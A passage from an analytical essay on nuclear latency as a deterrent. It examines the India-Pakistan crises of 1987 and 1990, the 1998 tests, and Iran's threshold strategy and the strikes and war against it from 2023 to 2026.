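These ideas overlap but have different implications for inspection. Perkovich's settlement would have needed inspectors to confirm that neither side had assembled its weapons, which they could hardly do without learning where the components were. According to Hagerty, ignorance of those locations helped keep the peace. Singh's version could work with or without inspection, because a government can announce that it has nuclear weapons and still store them in pieces.

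### Brasstacks, 1986–87

In late 1986 the Indian army began Brasstacks, some of the largest military manoeuvres since the Second World War. Pakistan feared that the exercise was cover for an attack on its southern province of Sindh, and moved forces towards the Indian state of Punjab, where Sikh separatists were in revolt. The most dangerous phase lasted no more than a week or two, and both sides then pulled back, with some help from American diplomats.

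Many Pakistanis believe that their nuclear programme deterred India during the 1987 crisis. President Zia ul-Haq and A. Q. Khan, the scientist most closely associated with Pakistan's uranium enrichment, both used the crisis to advertise the country's nuclear capability, but Chari and colleagues note that they did so only after it was over. Their statements therefore cannot explain why India held back. Indian leaders may have suspected the capability earlier, however, partly because the United States kept warning in public about Pakistan's progress.

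In *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hagerty says he thinks India and Pakistan nearly went to war during Brasstacks partly because Pakistan's capability was still so new, and he does not count the crisis as a success for deterrence. If he is right, a latent state may be in most danger when its rivals have started to take its programme seriously but do not yet fear a bomb. Chari and colleagues describe Brasstacks as India's last opportunity to destroy the Pakistani programme. India did not take it, and afterwards enlarged its stock of plutonium and improved its weapon designs and delivery systems.

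### The Kashmir crisis of 1990

The next crisis began with an uprising in the part of Kashmir that India controls. India accused Pakistan of training and arming the rebels, and each army misread the other's movements. Indian officers believed that Pakistani forces had stayed in the field after a large exercise and could attack within 24 to 48 hours. Pakistani officers worried about Indian tanks at a training range in the Rajasthan desert. Both prime ministers led weak governments and made belligerent speeches to satisfy critics at home.

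American intelligence put the chance of war at 10 to 20 per cent. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals. Gates told Pakistan's leaders that the American military had run war games of every possible conflict with India and that Pakistan won none of them. He told the Indians that a war might become nuclear. The crisis passed within two weeks. India announced that its tanks would return to their bases and proposed measures to prevent similar alarms, such as sharing more information about exercises.

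Most Pakistani officials thought India's nuclear programme was mature and advanced, although India may have had no usable weapon. Indian officials thought Pakistan had few bombs or none, and doubted that it could deliver them. According to Deshmukh, if Pakistan used a nuclear weapon, the Indian military had orders to go "full steam ahead" and dismember the country with conventional forces. A secret Indian analysis concluded that the Pakistani nuclear threat was not very significant, but the Indian air force still went on alert.

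India's politicians seem to have been more worried than its generals. Pakistan's foreign minister, Yaqub Khan, had visited New Delhi early in the crisis, and his remarks alarmed the prime minister, V. P. Singh, and the foreign minister, Inder Gujral. Whether he meant to make a nuclear threat is uncertain. Neither country conveyed such a threat to the American ambassadors or to Gates's team.

The most dramatic claims came three years later, when the American journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that General Beg had authorised technicians at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant, to assemble nuclear weapons. Hersh also described F-16 fighters on alert and a heavily guarded truck convoy leaving Kahuta. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director, told him the crisis was far more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis. William Burrows and Robert Windrem claimed in a later book that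 Pakistan had machined two bomb cores and could complete a weapon in as little as three hours.

The American diplomats who had been in the region rejected most of this. The air attaché in Islamabad called the claim about the F-16s silly, because the Pakistani air force kept the planes under three feet of concrete, where no satellite could have seen what they carried. Chari and colleagues consider Hersh's account largely inaccurate, but they think Pakistan "was doing something", because remarks by both the ambassador in Islamabad and the attaché implied that the Americans had noticed unusual truck movements.

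The trucks may have been a bluff. Pakistan had reason to fear an Indian attack on Sindh and, unlike India, had never tested a device. If it pretended to prepare its bombs where American satellites could see, Washington might restrain India or at least pass on the warning. No Pakistani leader has confirmed this, and Chari and colleagues admit that the case for it is circumstantial.

### Did latency keep the peace?

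The optimists' best evidence is a comparison with 1965. That year Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and India responded by sending its army across the ceasefire line, which led to a full-scale war. In 1990 India again faced infiltrators from Pakistan but fought them only on its own side of the line. Subrahmanyam attributed the difference to each side's knowledge that the other could quickly assemble nuclear weapons. General K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, agreed that "the nuclear equation" had made India's leaders hesitate to launch a conventional attack across the plains of Punjab.

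Sundarji's explanation is more persuasive than Pakistani claims about deterrence because he was describing restraint on his own side, which a soldier has little reason to invent. However, he and Subrahmanyam both wanted India to have nuclear weapons and gave their explanations after the crisis. Deshmukh's account of the military's orders suggests at least some of the planning assumed India could absorb a Pakistani nuclear strike and still win.

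Both countries also had other reasons not to fight. India would have had to send its army through Punjab and Kashmir, where much of the population was hostile to it. Pakistan was worried about unrest in Sindh. Both governments were trying to attract foreign investment, and with the Cold War ending, neither knew which foreign powers would support it. Chari and colleagues conclude that nuclear capabilities were one consideration but do not seem to have been decisive. On this evidence, latency probably made India's political leaders more cautious in 1990, but the crisis might well have ended peacefully without it.

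*Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis* (Fetter, 1996) makes a more general objection to Hagerty's optimism. Even if deterrence worked in 1990, one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The American space shuttle flew 24 successful missions before *Challenger* broke apart. If every crisis between India and Pakistan carried a one in ten chance of nuclear war, they would still have had an 81 per cent chance of getting through two safely. It would take about 300 crises without a nuclear war to be 95 per cent confident that the risk in each was below 1 per cent.

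Fetter also doubts that opacity makes deterrence stronger. A government that knows little about its rival's weapons may be cautious, but it may also underestimate them and take more risks. Secrecy can hide mistakes from the people who would otherwise correct them, as when the Soviet Union failed to camouflage its missile sites in Cuba properly. Uncertainty about success also doesn't stop generals from planning a first strike. In 1961 the American military expected some Soviet nuclear weapons to survive a pre-emptive attack and hit the United States, but it still thought such an attack should allow the United States to prevail.

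Hagerty's argument is stronger on the narrower question of what happened in 1990. He found little evidence that either country prepared a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and the officials whom Chari and colleagues interviewed did not expect one. To attack the other's weapons, each country would have needed to locate all of them, which was impossible for Pakistan and would have been very difficult for India. As Fetter himself points out, an unassembled arsenal carries little risk of accidental or unauthorised use, but its survival depends on keeping the components hidden. Both countries apparently kept theirs hidden in 1990.

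The critics' most serious evidence is Pakistan's reported move towards assembly. If Hersh was right, Pakistan stopped relying on unassembled weapons as soon as it felt seriously threatened. This is how Schelling expected a race to rearm to begin, but there is no evidence that India knew of the preparations or hurried to match them. Pakistan may even have had a brief monopoly on usable nuclear weapons without trying to exploit it. That would count slightly against Schelling's prediction, though a country with one or two untested bombs and a much weaker army could not have disarmed India.

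### Why the arrangement ended in 1998

India conducted five underground tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, as Clary recounts in *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* (2023). Pakistan followed with its own tests later that month. The two countries were not in a military crisis at the time, so longer-term pressures must explain the tests.

Indian officials pointed to external threats, especially China's help for Pakistan. Woolsey told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that China had probably given Pakistan some help with nuclear weapons before 1992, and that China saw a nuclear-armed Pakistan as a counterweight to India. An article in The Hindu argues that this help, which it says included a weapon design and missiles, compelled India to acquire nuclear weapons. But most of these threats were years old by 1998, and earlier Indian governments had faced them without testing.

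India tested in 1998 under a government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party whose arrival in office, Chari and colleagues write, was what it took to push the country into testing. Many Indian supporters of the bomb also saw it as a mark of great-power status, since all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council had one. Still, the BJP inherited a programme that was ready to test. In February 1996, before the party had led a national government, CIA director John Deutch told senators that India was preparing a test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim* (1996).

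Arms control treaties in the mid-1990s pressed India to decide soon whether to test. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, making permanent a system that recognised five nuclear powers and excluded India. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature the following year. India had tested only once, with a design from the early 1970s, and could foresee that testing would soon become much harder. Chari and colleagues argue that American pressure to sign both treaties turned Indian opinion further in favour of using the nuclear option while it was still available. A treaty meant to close that option can force a threshold state to decide, because the state can wait only while the option remains open.

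Doubts about whether untested weapons would deter anyone may have mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker. General V. N. Sharma, India's army chief in 1990, dismissed the nuclear talk of that year as "bluff and bluster" and said that a country's real strength is what it has in its pocket. A military that thinks this way is unlikely to be satisfied with stored components. However, India's leading nuclear strategists mostly did not regard the bomb as a weapon for fighting wars, and worried less about its technical performance than about India's standing in the world.

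The treaties best explain why the question of testing became urgent for India in the mid-1990s, and the BJP's victory explains why India tested in 1998. China and Pakistan gave every Indian government a reason to keep the nuclear option open. Pakistan's decision to test is easier to explain, because its programme had always been a response to India's. Deutch assumed in 1996 that if one country tested, the other would follow.

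The 1998 tests ended the secrecy, and with it Hagerty's opaque deterrence, but Singh's recessed deterrence survived because neither country immediately put its weapons on alert. Chari and colleagues thought that even in 2002 neither had deployed a fully operational weapon. *India's Recessed Deterrence* (2019) describes India as still keeping its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft.

### How far the case applies to a disarmed world

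South Asia offers some encouragement to supporters of virtual arsenals. For about a decade, India and Pakistan, hostile neighbours with a disputed border, could each have had usable bombs within days or weeks. They went through two serious crises in that time, and neither attacked the other's nuclear plants.

India and Pakistan practiced latent nuclear deterrence without the inspections that a disarmed world would need. Neither knew where the other kept its components, which protected both from a first strike. Inspections would weaken that protection, a conflict Mazarr did not know how to resolve. Perkovich's verified settlement would have shown whether two rivals could remain calm while knowing that much about each other, but India and Pakistan never tried it.

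India and Pakistan also had outside help that disarmed great powers would lack. The United States watched both armies by satellite, and Gates offered to have the CIA monitor the border and share what it saw with both sides. The threat of American sanctions was one reason neither country built weapons openly. In a reconstitution race among great powers, the United States would probably be competing itself, and no stronger outsider could calm or punish the competitors. Those powers would also be rebuilding from tested designs and might produce hundreds of weapons, so the winner could do much more harm than Pakistan could have in 1990.

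The way the arrangement ended challenges Schell more directly, because he relied on the prospect of a matching response to stop governments from rearming. India had every reason to expect Pakistan to match its tests, and because it had the stronger conventional forces, it had more to lose from an openly nuclear Pakistan. It tested anyway, because it also cared about China, its status and an approaching deadline. However, India was not breaking a disarmament treaty, and the penalties for breaking one might have changed its decision.

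## Iran from 2023 to 2026

India and Pakistan each faced a rival at roughly the same stage of nuclear development, but Iran's main adversaries, Israel and the United States, already had nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces. By 2023 Iran could have made the material for a bomb within weeks, and in 2024 its officials began to threaten openly to build one if Israel attacked. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants anyway in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States started a much larger war against Iran.

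The most detailed study of how Iran used its position is Eric Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*. Brewer worked on counterproliferation at the US National Security Council and now works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. He draws on public statements, press reports and his conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. These are good sources on why Western governments acted as they did, but he has to infer what Iran's leaders believed, mostly from what they said and did in public.

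### How Iran reached the threshold

Iran had a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003, when it stopped because of international pressure and fear of attack. It then turned to hedging and concentrated on enriching uranium. Brewer classes it as a hard hedger in Narang's scheme, because it had most of the pieces of a weapons programme and an open debate about the bomb, but had not decided to build one. Officials often cited a religious ruling against nuclear weapons issued by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

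In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent and keep only a small stock of enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted Iran to be about a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond if it broke the agreement. Iran kept its enrichment industry, so it could still hedge, but more slowly and under close inspection.

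President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran observed the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access to look for undeclared nuclear work, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The collapse of the agreement brought Iran closer to a bomb and made its restraint harder to check.

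The second column of the table gives the stock of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, on the day Israel attacked in 2025. The figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The last column, calculated by simple arithmetic, shows why 60 per cent is so close to weapons grade. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and reaching 60 per cent already removes nearly all of it.

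| Share of uranium-235 | Iran's stock, 13 June 2025 | Other uranium left per kilogram of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | – | 140 kg |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 49 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 19 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 4 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 0.7 kg |
| 90% (weapons grade) | None known | 0.1 kg |

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* explains that, by the IAEA's yardstick, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks. Brewer says Iran could have used the 60 per cent material directly in a crude device. In June 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran might need a year, or only a few months, to produce a finished weapon.

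### A confident start

On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas, which Iran supported, attacked Israel, and Israel invaded Gaza later that month. Other groups that Iran armed in Lebanon, Iraq, Syria and Yemen also attacked Israel, American troops and merchant ships. Iran wanted the war to hurt Israel and the United States without the fighting reaching its own territory. To achieve this, it relied on the allied militias, its missiles and drones, and its ability to build a nuclear bomb.

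In these first months Iran used its nuclear programme mainly to discourage American retaliation and diplomatic pressure. It threatened only to expand enrichment, and the threat seems to have worked for a while. The United States declined to censure Iran at IAEA board meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, and persuaded its European allies to hold off too. Western diplomats said at the time that Washington feared Iran would respond by enlarging its programme and escalating in the region.

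This is the best evidence in the case that Iran's latency changed an opponent's behaviour, because officials cited the nuclear danger as a reason when they made the decision. But a censure resolution is a minor matter, and Fuhrmann expects latency to fail in minor disputes. Iran avoided this problem by making a smaller threat, which it could carry out easily and repeatedly by running its centrifuges harder.

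The evidence on military retaliation is weaker. Iran's allies attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States first struck back in October 2023. Brewer thinks fear of nuclear expansion probably contributed to this restraint, but the United States also wanted to prevent a regional war and had not yet moved enough forces into place. This restraint ended when a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024. Five days later American aircraft hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made its allies there stop their attacks, which by then numbered more than 170.

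Iranian officials seem to have concluded that their strategy was working. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. His predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had already made. Iran had returned to a faster rate of producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It diluted a little of this stock early in 2024, after Western warnings, but not enough to change its breakout time.

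### The exchanges of April and October 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Iran responded on 13 April by firing more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, its nuclear threats became explicit. The Revolutionary Guard officer responsible for defending the nuclear sites said Iran would reconsider its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if Iran's existence were threatened, "there will be no choice but to change our military doctrine".

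This was what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, and Iran hoped it would prevent attacks on its territory, above all on its nuclear plants. On 19 April Israel destroyed some air-defence equipment protecting a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself. Iranian officials may have taken this as a success, but Israel may also have had other reasons for holding back. The United States had urged it to show restraint, and Israel and its partners had shot down most of the missiles and drones that Iran launched, so Israel had less damage to avenge. Israel's choice of target also suggested that it could have hit the nuclear site.

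Over the next six months Iran lost much of its conventional protection. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel but caused little damage. Israel replied on 26 October by bombing missile factories and destroying the Russian-made S-300 systems that were Iran's best air defences. An American official told reporters that Iran was now essentially defenceless.

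Israel again did not attack the enrichment plants. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the October strikes had not affected any nuclear facilities, according to Report's *Grossi*. Israel did hit a building where Iran had tested explosives for its old weapons programme. Brewer thinks American pressure explains Israel's restraint better than fear of an Iranian bomb does. The Biden administration opposed an attack on the nuclear sites, and Israel did not want to endanger American military aid. Israel attacked the sites eight months later, when a different American president did not object.

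Latency may still have worked indirectly. Brewer says that the escalation American leaders wanted to avoid might have included Iran leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or building a bomb. If this possibility influenced them, Iran's programme helped protect its plants through its effect on the United States, Israel's protector, even though it did not deter Israel itself. The size of this effect is unclear, since Washington had other reasons to want the war to end.

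Iran made fewer nuclear threats in the autumn, although an attack on its plants looked more likely than in April. Eslami told reporters that leaving the treaty would require a parliamentary vote and 90 days' notice. Brewer takes this as a sign that Iran had begun to see its threats as dangerous. The threats had also become less believable. Officials had named different red lines, including any attack on Iranian soil, and by early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all of them, but Iran had not built a bomb.

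However, Iran was secretly moving closer to a nuclear weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a weapon. By July, American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore faster ways to make a crude weapon. Its rivals could therefore see that its public restraint was partly false.

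### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning, before inspectors could see the plant. Over twelve days Israel bombed nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan.

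Iran's threats had been meant to prevent this attack. Brewer suggests that Israel doubted Iran would carry them out, and that Israel's excellent intelligence made it confident of detecting any dash for a bomb and stopping it in time. Israel also feared that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. Israel could hold both beliefs because it could expect bombing to lower p, the chance of an Iranian bomb after an attack, while Iran's weapons research had raised q, the chance of one without an attack.

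Neither American nor Israeli intelligence believed that Khamenei had ordered a weapon. This may have reassured Israel less than it would have a few years earlier, because Iran now needed so little time after an order. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles.

Trump claimed that the strikes had obliterated the programme and set it back by decades. Anews' *Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that Grossi called the damage "very considerable" but thought "annihilated" was too strong. He expected severe damage to the centrifuges under the mountain at Fordow because they are very sensitive to vibration, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. But the strikes did not eliminate the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, much of which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

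Iran's response was much milder than its threats. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA but remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody outside the country has reported evidence that it decided to build a bomb. Israel seems to have been right to doubt the threat. It is harder to say whether Iran lacked the will to build a bomb or only the means, because the bombing had damaged its plants and killed some of the people it would have needed.

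### The war of 2026

Iran was a much weaker threshold state after June 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but the agreement soon collapsed. United Nations resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium came back into force on 28 September. In October Grossi said Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to Israel National News. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for a full account of the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated the day before the war, records that inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged nuclear facilities since June 2025 but none of the bombed ones.

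Diplomacy was still under way when the war began. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspection. They planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and their first strikes killed Khamenei.

The purpose of this war is disputed. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Trump has long insisted he wanted to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Brewer writes that the attackers aimed to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces, and that Iran's weakness, widespread protests and fears that it would rebuild its military led to the attack. The two aims are compatible, since a new government might have given up the nuclear programme.

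By the 2026 war, Iran had little latency left to deter an attack. It still had its uranium, but outsiders knew of no working enrichment plant, so it no longer clearly met Fuhrmann's first condition. The war is therefore weaker evidence against latent deterrence than the June 2025 attack, when Iran's plants were running and its breakout time was a week or two.

Iran fought back with conventional weapons. It attacked American bases and energy plants around the Gulf, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but no truce has lasted. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that fighting resumed only 15 days after a ceasefire agreement in June, according to ETV Bharat's *یورینیم تنازع پر امریکہ ایران مذاکرات تعطل کا شکار* (2026). In July, after more exchanges of fire, Trump told reporters he thought the arrangement was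 over, according to The Media Line's *US Says Nuclear Talks With Iran Continue Despite Recent Strikes*. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported that American forces struck Iran again in November.

Talks through mediators continued into December. US Vice President JD Vance received officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates on 3 December to coordinate contacts with Iran, and Iran's president said the next day that his country was still ready for dialogue, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*.

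### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the 60 per cent enriched uranium is. Grossi believes most of it is at Isfahan. Satellite images from 9 June 2025, four days before Israel attacked, show a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there, and the IAEA suspects they held highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that the tunnels may contain more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu*. Some of the rest may be at Natanz.

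In June 2026 CNN reported that Iran had collapsed tunnels leading to the stockpile and laid mines at the entrances. American intelligence sources said this would complicate any attempt to remove or destroy the uranium and could help Iran claim that it had no access to it (Crissy, 2026, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*). The obstacles make the uranium safer from attack, but they would also slow Iran down if it wanted the uranium for a bomb, and foreign satellites might notice the digging. Ford warned of much the same tradeoff when he discussed components sealed in caverns.

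Breakout estimates for Iran are now little more than guesses. They depend on how long it would take to reach the uranium and how many centrifuges survived, and the IAEA knows neither. The agency is also increasingly worried about the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran announced in June 2025, which no inspector has seen. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that even its exact location is unconfirmed.

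Some evidence suggests that Iran has not been rebuilding. Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repair or reconstruction work at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. He could speak only about known sites. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, has found a large underground complex under construction in a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. Work began in December 2025, and analysts cannot tell whether the complex has a nuclear purpose, according to Maalaimalar's *அணுசக்தி தளங்களுக்கு அருகே நிலத்தடி வளாகத்தை கட்டும் ஈரான்*.

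Since the war began, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran's refusal is an example of the conflict between inspection and survivability that Mazarr could not resolve.

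The enriched uranium stockpile is now the main obstacle to a settlement. Khaleej Times' *Iran's enriched uranium will be 'turned over' to US or destroyed* (2026) reported that Trump demanded in May that Iran hand it over or destroy it in front of witnesses. Araghchi says it must not leave the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). He has also asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it within two months and the war resumed. This time the threshold state is the one demanding assurance, because Iran has little reason to give up its uranium if it expects to be attacked afterwards.

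### Did buried plants and restraint help?

Fuhrmann expected working plants at several sites to discourage an attack. Iran had them at Natanz and Fordow, the second deep inside a mountain, and it had more than a dozen other nuclear facilities. This did not prevent the attack, but it saved the uranium and made Israel more dependent on the United States, the only country with bombs heavy enough to threaten Fordow. Burying the plants therefore gave Washington more influence over whether an attack took place, which helped Iran under Biden but not under Trump.

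With Iran's air defences gone, Israel and the United States could damage the plants, watch for repairs and strike again, whereas the earlier calculations treated a strike as a single attempt that either destroys a programme or fails. Dispersal gives much less protection against an enemy that can keep coming back. Building underground can also look suspicious, because a rival cannot easily tell whether the aim is to protect sites from attack or to hide them. Eslami insists that Iran's aim was protection, according to JNS's *Iran*.

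The claim that restraint lowers the risk is harder to test, because Iran showed little restraint that its rivals could check. Brewer thinks Iran met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions, with a caveat about the last, because its leader had not ordered it to build a bomb. If so, latent deterrence should have worked, and the attack is evidence against Fuhrmann's theory. But Fuhrmann's remedy was restraint that rivals can see. Iran had a stock of 60 per cent uranium with little civilian use, had reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and was secretly doing weapons-related research. If restraint means reassuring conduct, Iran did not meet the condition, and the attack does not contradict the theory.

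The second definition fits the logic of deterrence better because Israel could respond only to what it saw and suspected. It also makes the theory easier to defend after the fact. Brewer himself notes that, with Iran so close to a bomb, decision-makers might see the lack of an order to build one as "a distinction without a difference".

In the months before the 2026 war, Iran had apparently stopped enriching and was negotiating, yet the United States and Israel attacked. This would be stronger evidence that restraint fails to prevent attack if Iran had stopped by choice and let inspectors confirm it. Bombing had stopped its plants, and the IAEA had noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran would not let inspectors see the stockpile, saying that inspections would endanger its security while the threat of attack continued. It had become very difficult for Iran to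 prove restraint without exposing what it had left.

### Four explanations

Brewer concludes that the threshold strategy failed. He argues that attacks on Iran became more severe as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, and that the programme eventually provoked the attack it was meant to prevent. The sequence of events supports him. However, Israel's trauma after 7 October, the defeat of Iran's allies and the arrival of a new American president all fell in the same two years, and any of them might have led to an attack without further nuclear progress.

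A more favourable explanation is that latency worked as a deterrent for two decades, until the forces supporting it weakened. No country openly bombed Iran's nuclear plants between 2003 and 2025, although saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, damaged some of them and killed scientists. Israel attacked only after Iran's allied militias, missiles and air defences were badly weakened. But Brewer suggests that these forces may have deterred Israel in the earlier years. If so, they were protecting the nuclear programme, and it is hard to credit latency with protecting Iran.

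Others might say Iran came too close to a bomb without offering any assurance that it would stop. This follows from Volpe's argument that states near a weapon can make believable threats but not believable promises. This view explains why Israel was so alarmed by the weapons research, which Brewer calls a key factor in the decision to attack. It explains less well why the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, when Iran was further from a bomb, unless they thought the hidden uranium was just as dangerous.

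The last two explanations may both be right. The earlier formula for when a strike is worthwhile uses V for the gain from a successful strike, C for the harm from retaliation if the strike fails, and W for the value of waiting. This example uses invented numbers, with V set to 10.

| Change in Iran's position | C | W | A strike pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −5 | 86% |
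| Militias and missiles weakened | 40 | −5 | 70% |
| Weapons research discovered | 100 | −30 | 64% |
| Both | 40 | −30 | 20% |

A strike is worthwhile at poor odds only if both changes occur, because after just one the attacker still needs to be fairly sure of success. In Iran's case both happened within about a year, so the timing of the attack cannot show which mattered more.

Finally, the attackers may have wanted more than the end of the nuclear programme. Israel killed Iran's top commanders in the first hours of the June 2025 attack, and Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up to their government. The 2026 war went much further. If the aim was to remove a hostile government, then B, the gain from attacking apart from its effect on the nuclear programme, was very large, and a threat merely to build a bomb was unlikely to outweigh it. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is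 ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports that Trump and Vance still say the war was about the bomb, but they were defending an unpopular war after losing the Senate, so their statements are not neutral evidence. This explanation is much stronger for 2026 than for 2025, when the nuclear sites were among the main targets.

Government records could eventually help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
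|---|---|
| Latency failed | Israeli ministers in 2024 and 2025 gave little weight to the chance that an attack would lead Iran to build a bomb |
| Deterrence lost its supports | Israel rejected earlier plans to attack mainly because of Hezbollah and Iran's missiles |
| Iran came too close without assurance | Israel decided to attack after learning of the work on a crude device |
| The attackers wanted more | Iran offered to give up its uranium in February 2026, under inspection, and the attackers went ahead anyway |

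On present evidence, Iran's weak defences and alarming nuclear progress together best explain why Israel attacked in June 2025, and Trump's consent determined when it could act. Explaining the war of 2026 requires considering wider aims. Latency probably led to some diplomatic restraint towards Iran early on, and may have strengthened American opposition to an Israeli strike in 2024. There is no good evidence that it ever deterred Israel directly.

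### What governments have learned so far

Iran's behaviour is the clearest evidence of the lessons governments have drawn. It has sealed its uranium underground and treats inspectors as a possible source of information for its enemies. It has not publicly said it will build a bomb. It also seems to rely more on its ability to block the Strait of Hormuz, which The Jerusalem Post described in September as its main card. Iran can carry out that threat at once and without uranium.

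The lessons for the attackers are less clear. Trump says he would do it again, but he has acknowledged the war's effect on fuel prices, and Vance has blamed it for the Republicans' election losses. These problems came from a long conventional war, not from an Iranian bomb. They might make a future president more cautious about attacking a threshold state that can disrupt the world economy, but would have little bearing on a decision to attack one that cannot.

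Much less is known about what governments outside the war have concluded. Some commentators predict that other governments will now want a finished weapon, since Iran's unfinished one did not protect it. It is just as plausible that they will stay further from the threshold, since approaching it was so dangerous for Iran. Continued interest in nuclear weapons elsewhere does not settle the question, because some of it, including South Korea's, began well before the strikes. A change in a government's enrichment plans or terms for inspectors would be better evidence if the government gave Iran as the reason.

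## Using latency to gain commitments from allies

A government can also use its nuclear latency to put pressure on an ally. If the United States wants to keep a country it protects from getting the bomb, the chance that the country might build one gives it a reason to offer better protection. In 1975 American intelligence analysts observed that several allies had tried this. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, reports that Australia, Italy, South Korea and West Germany had asked for more military aid or firmer defence commitments, while Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa. The CIA expected such cases to "become more common".

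Strategists call this compellence, which means making another state do something, whereas deterrence means persuading it not to. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to change course, often in public and at some expense. The distinction is less clear when an ally only wants to stop its protector from withdrawing troops.

### Why a protector fears its ally's bomb

The United States fears an enemy's bomb mainly because it limits what American forces can do to that enemy. An ally's bomb causes different problems, and *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe, 2024) describes three of them. One is entrapment, in which an ally with nuclear weapons takes more risks and drags its protector into a war. Kennedy administration officials feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany would push for reunification with the East and start a crisis with the Soviet Union.

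Another problem was control during a crisis. A West German arsenal would have been small, vulnerable and outside American command. West Germany might have felt it had to use its weapons at the start of a war, before Soviet forces could destroy them. American officials also feared that if one ally built the bomb, others would follow. A handful of countries had considered building one after China's first test in 1964.

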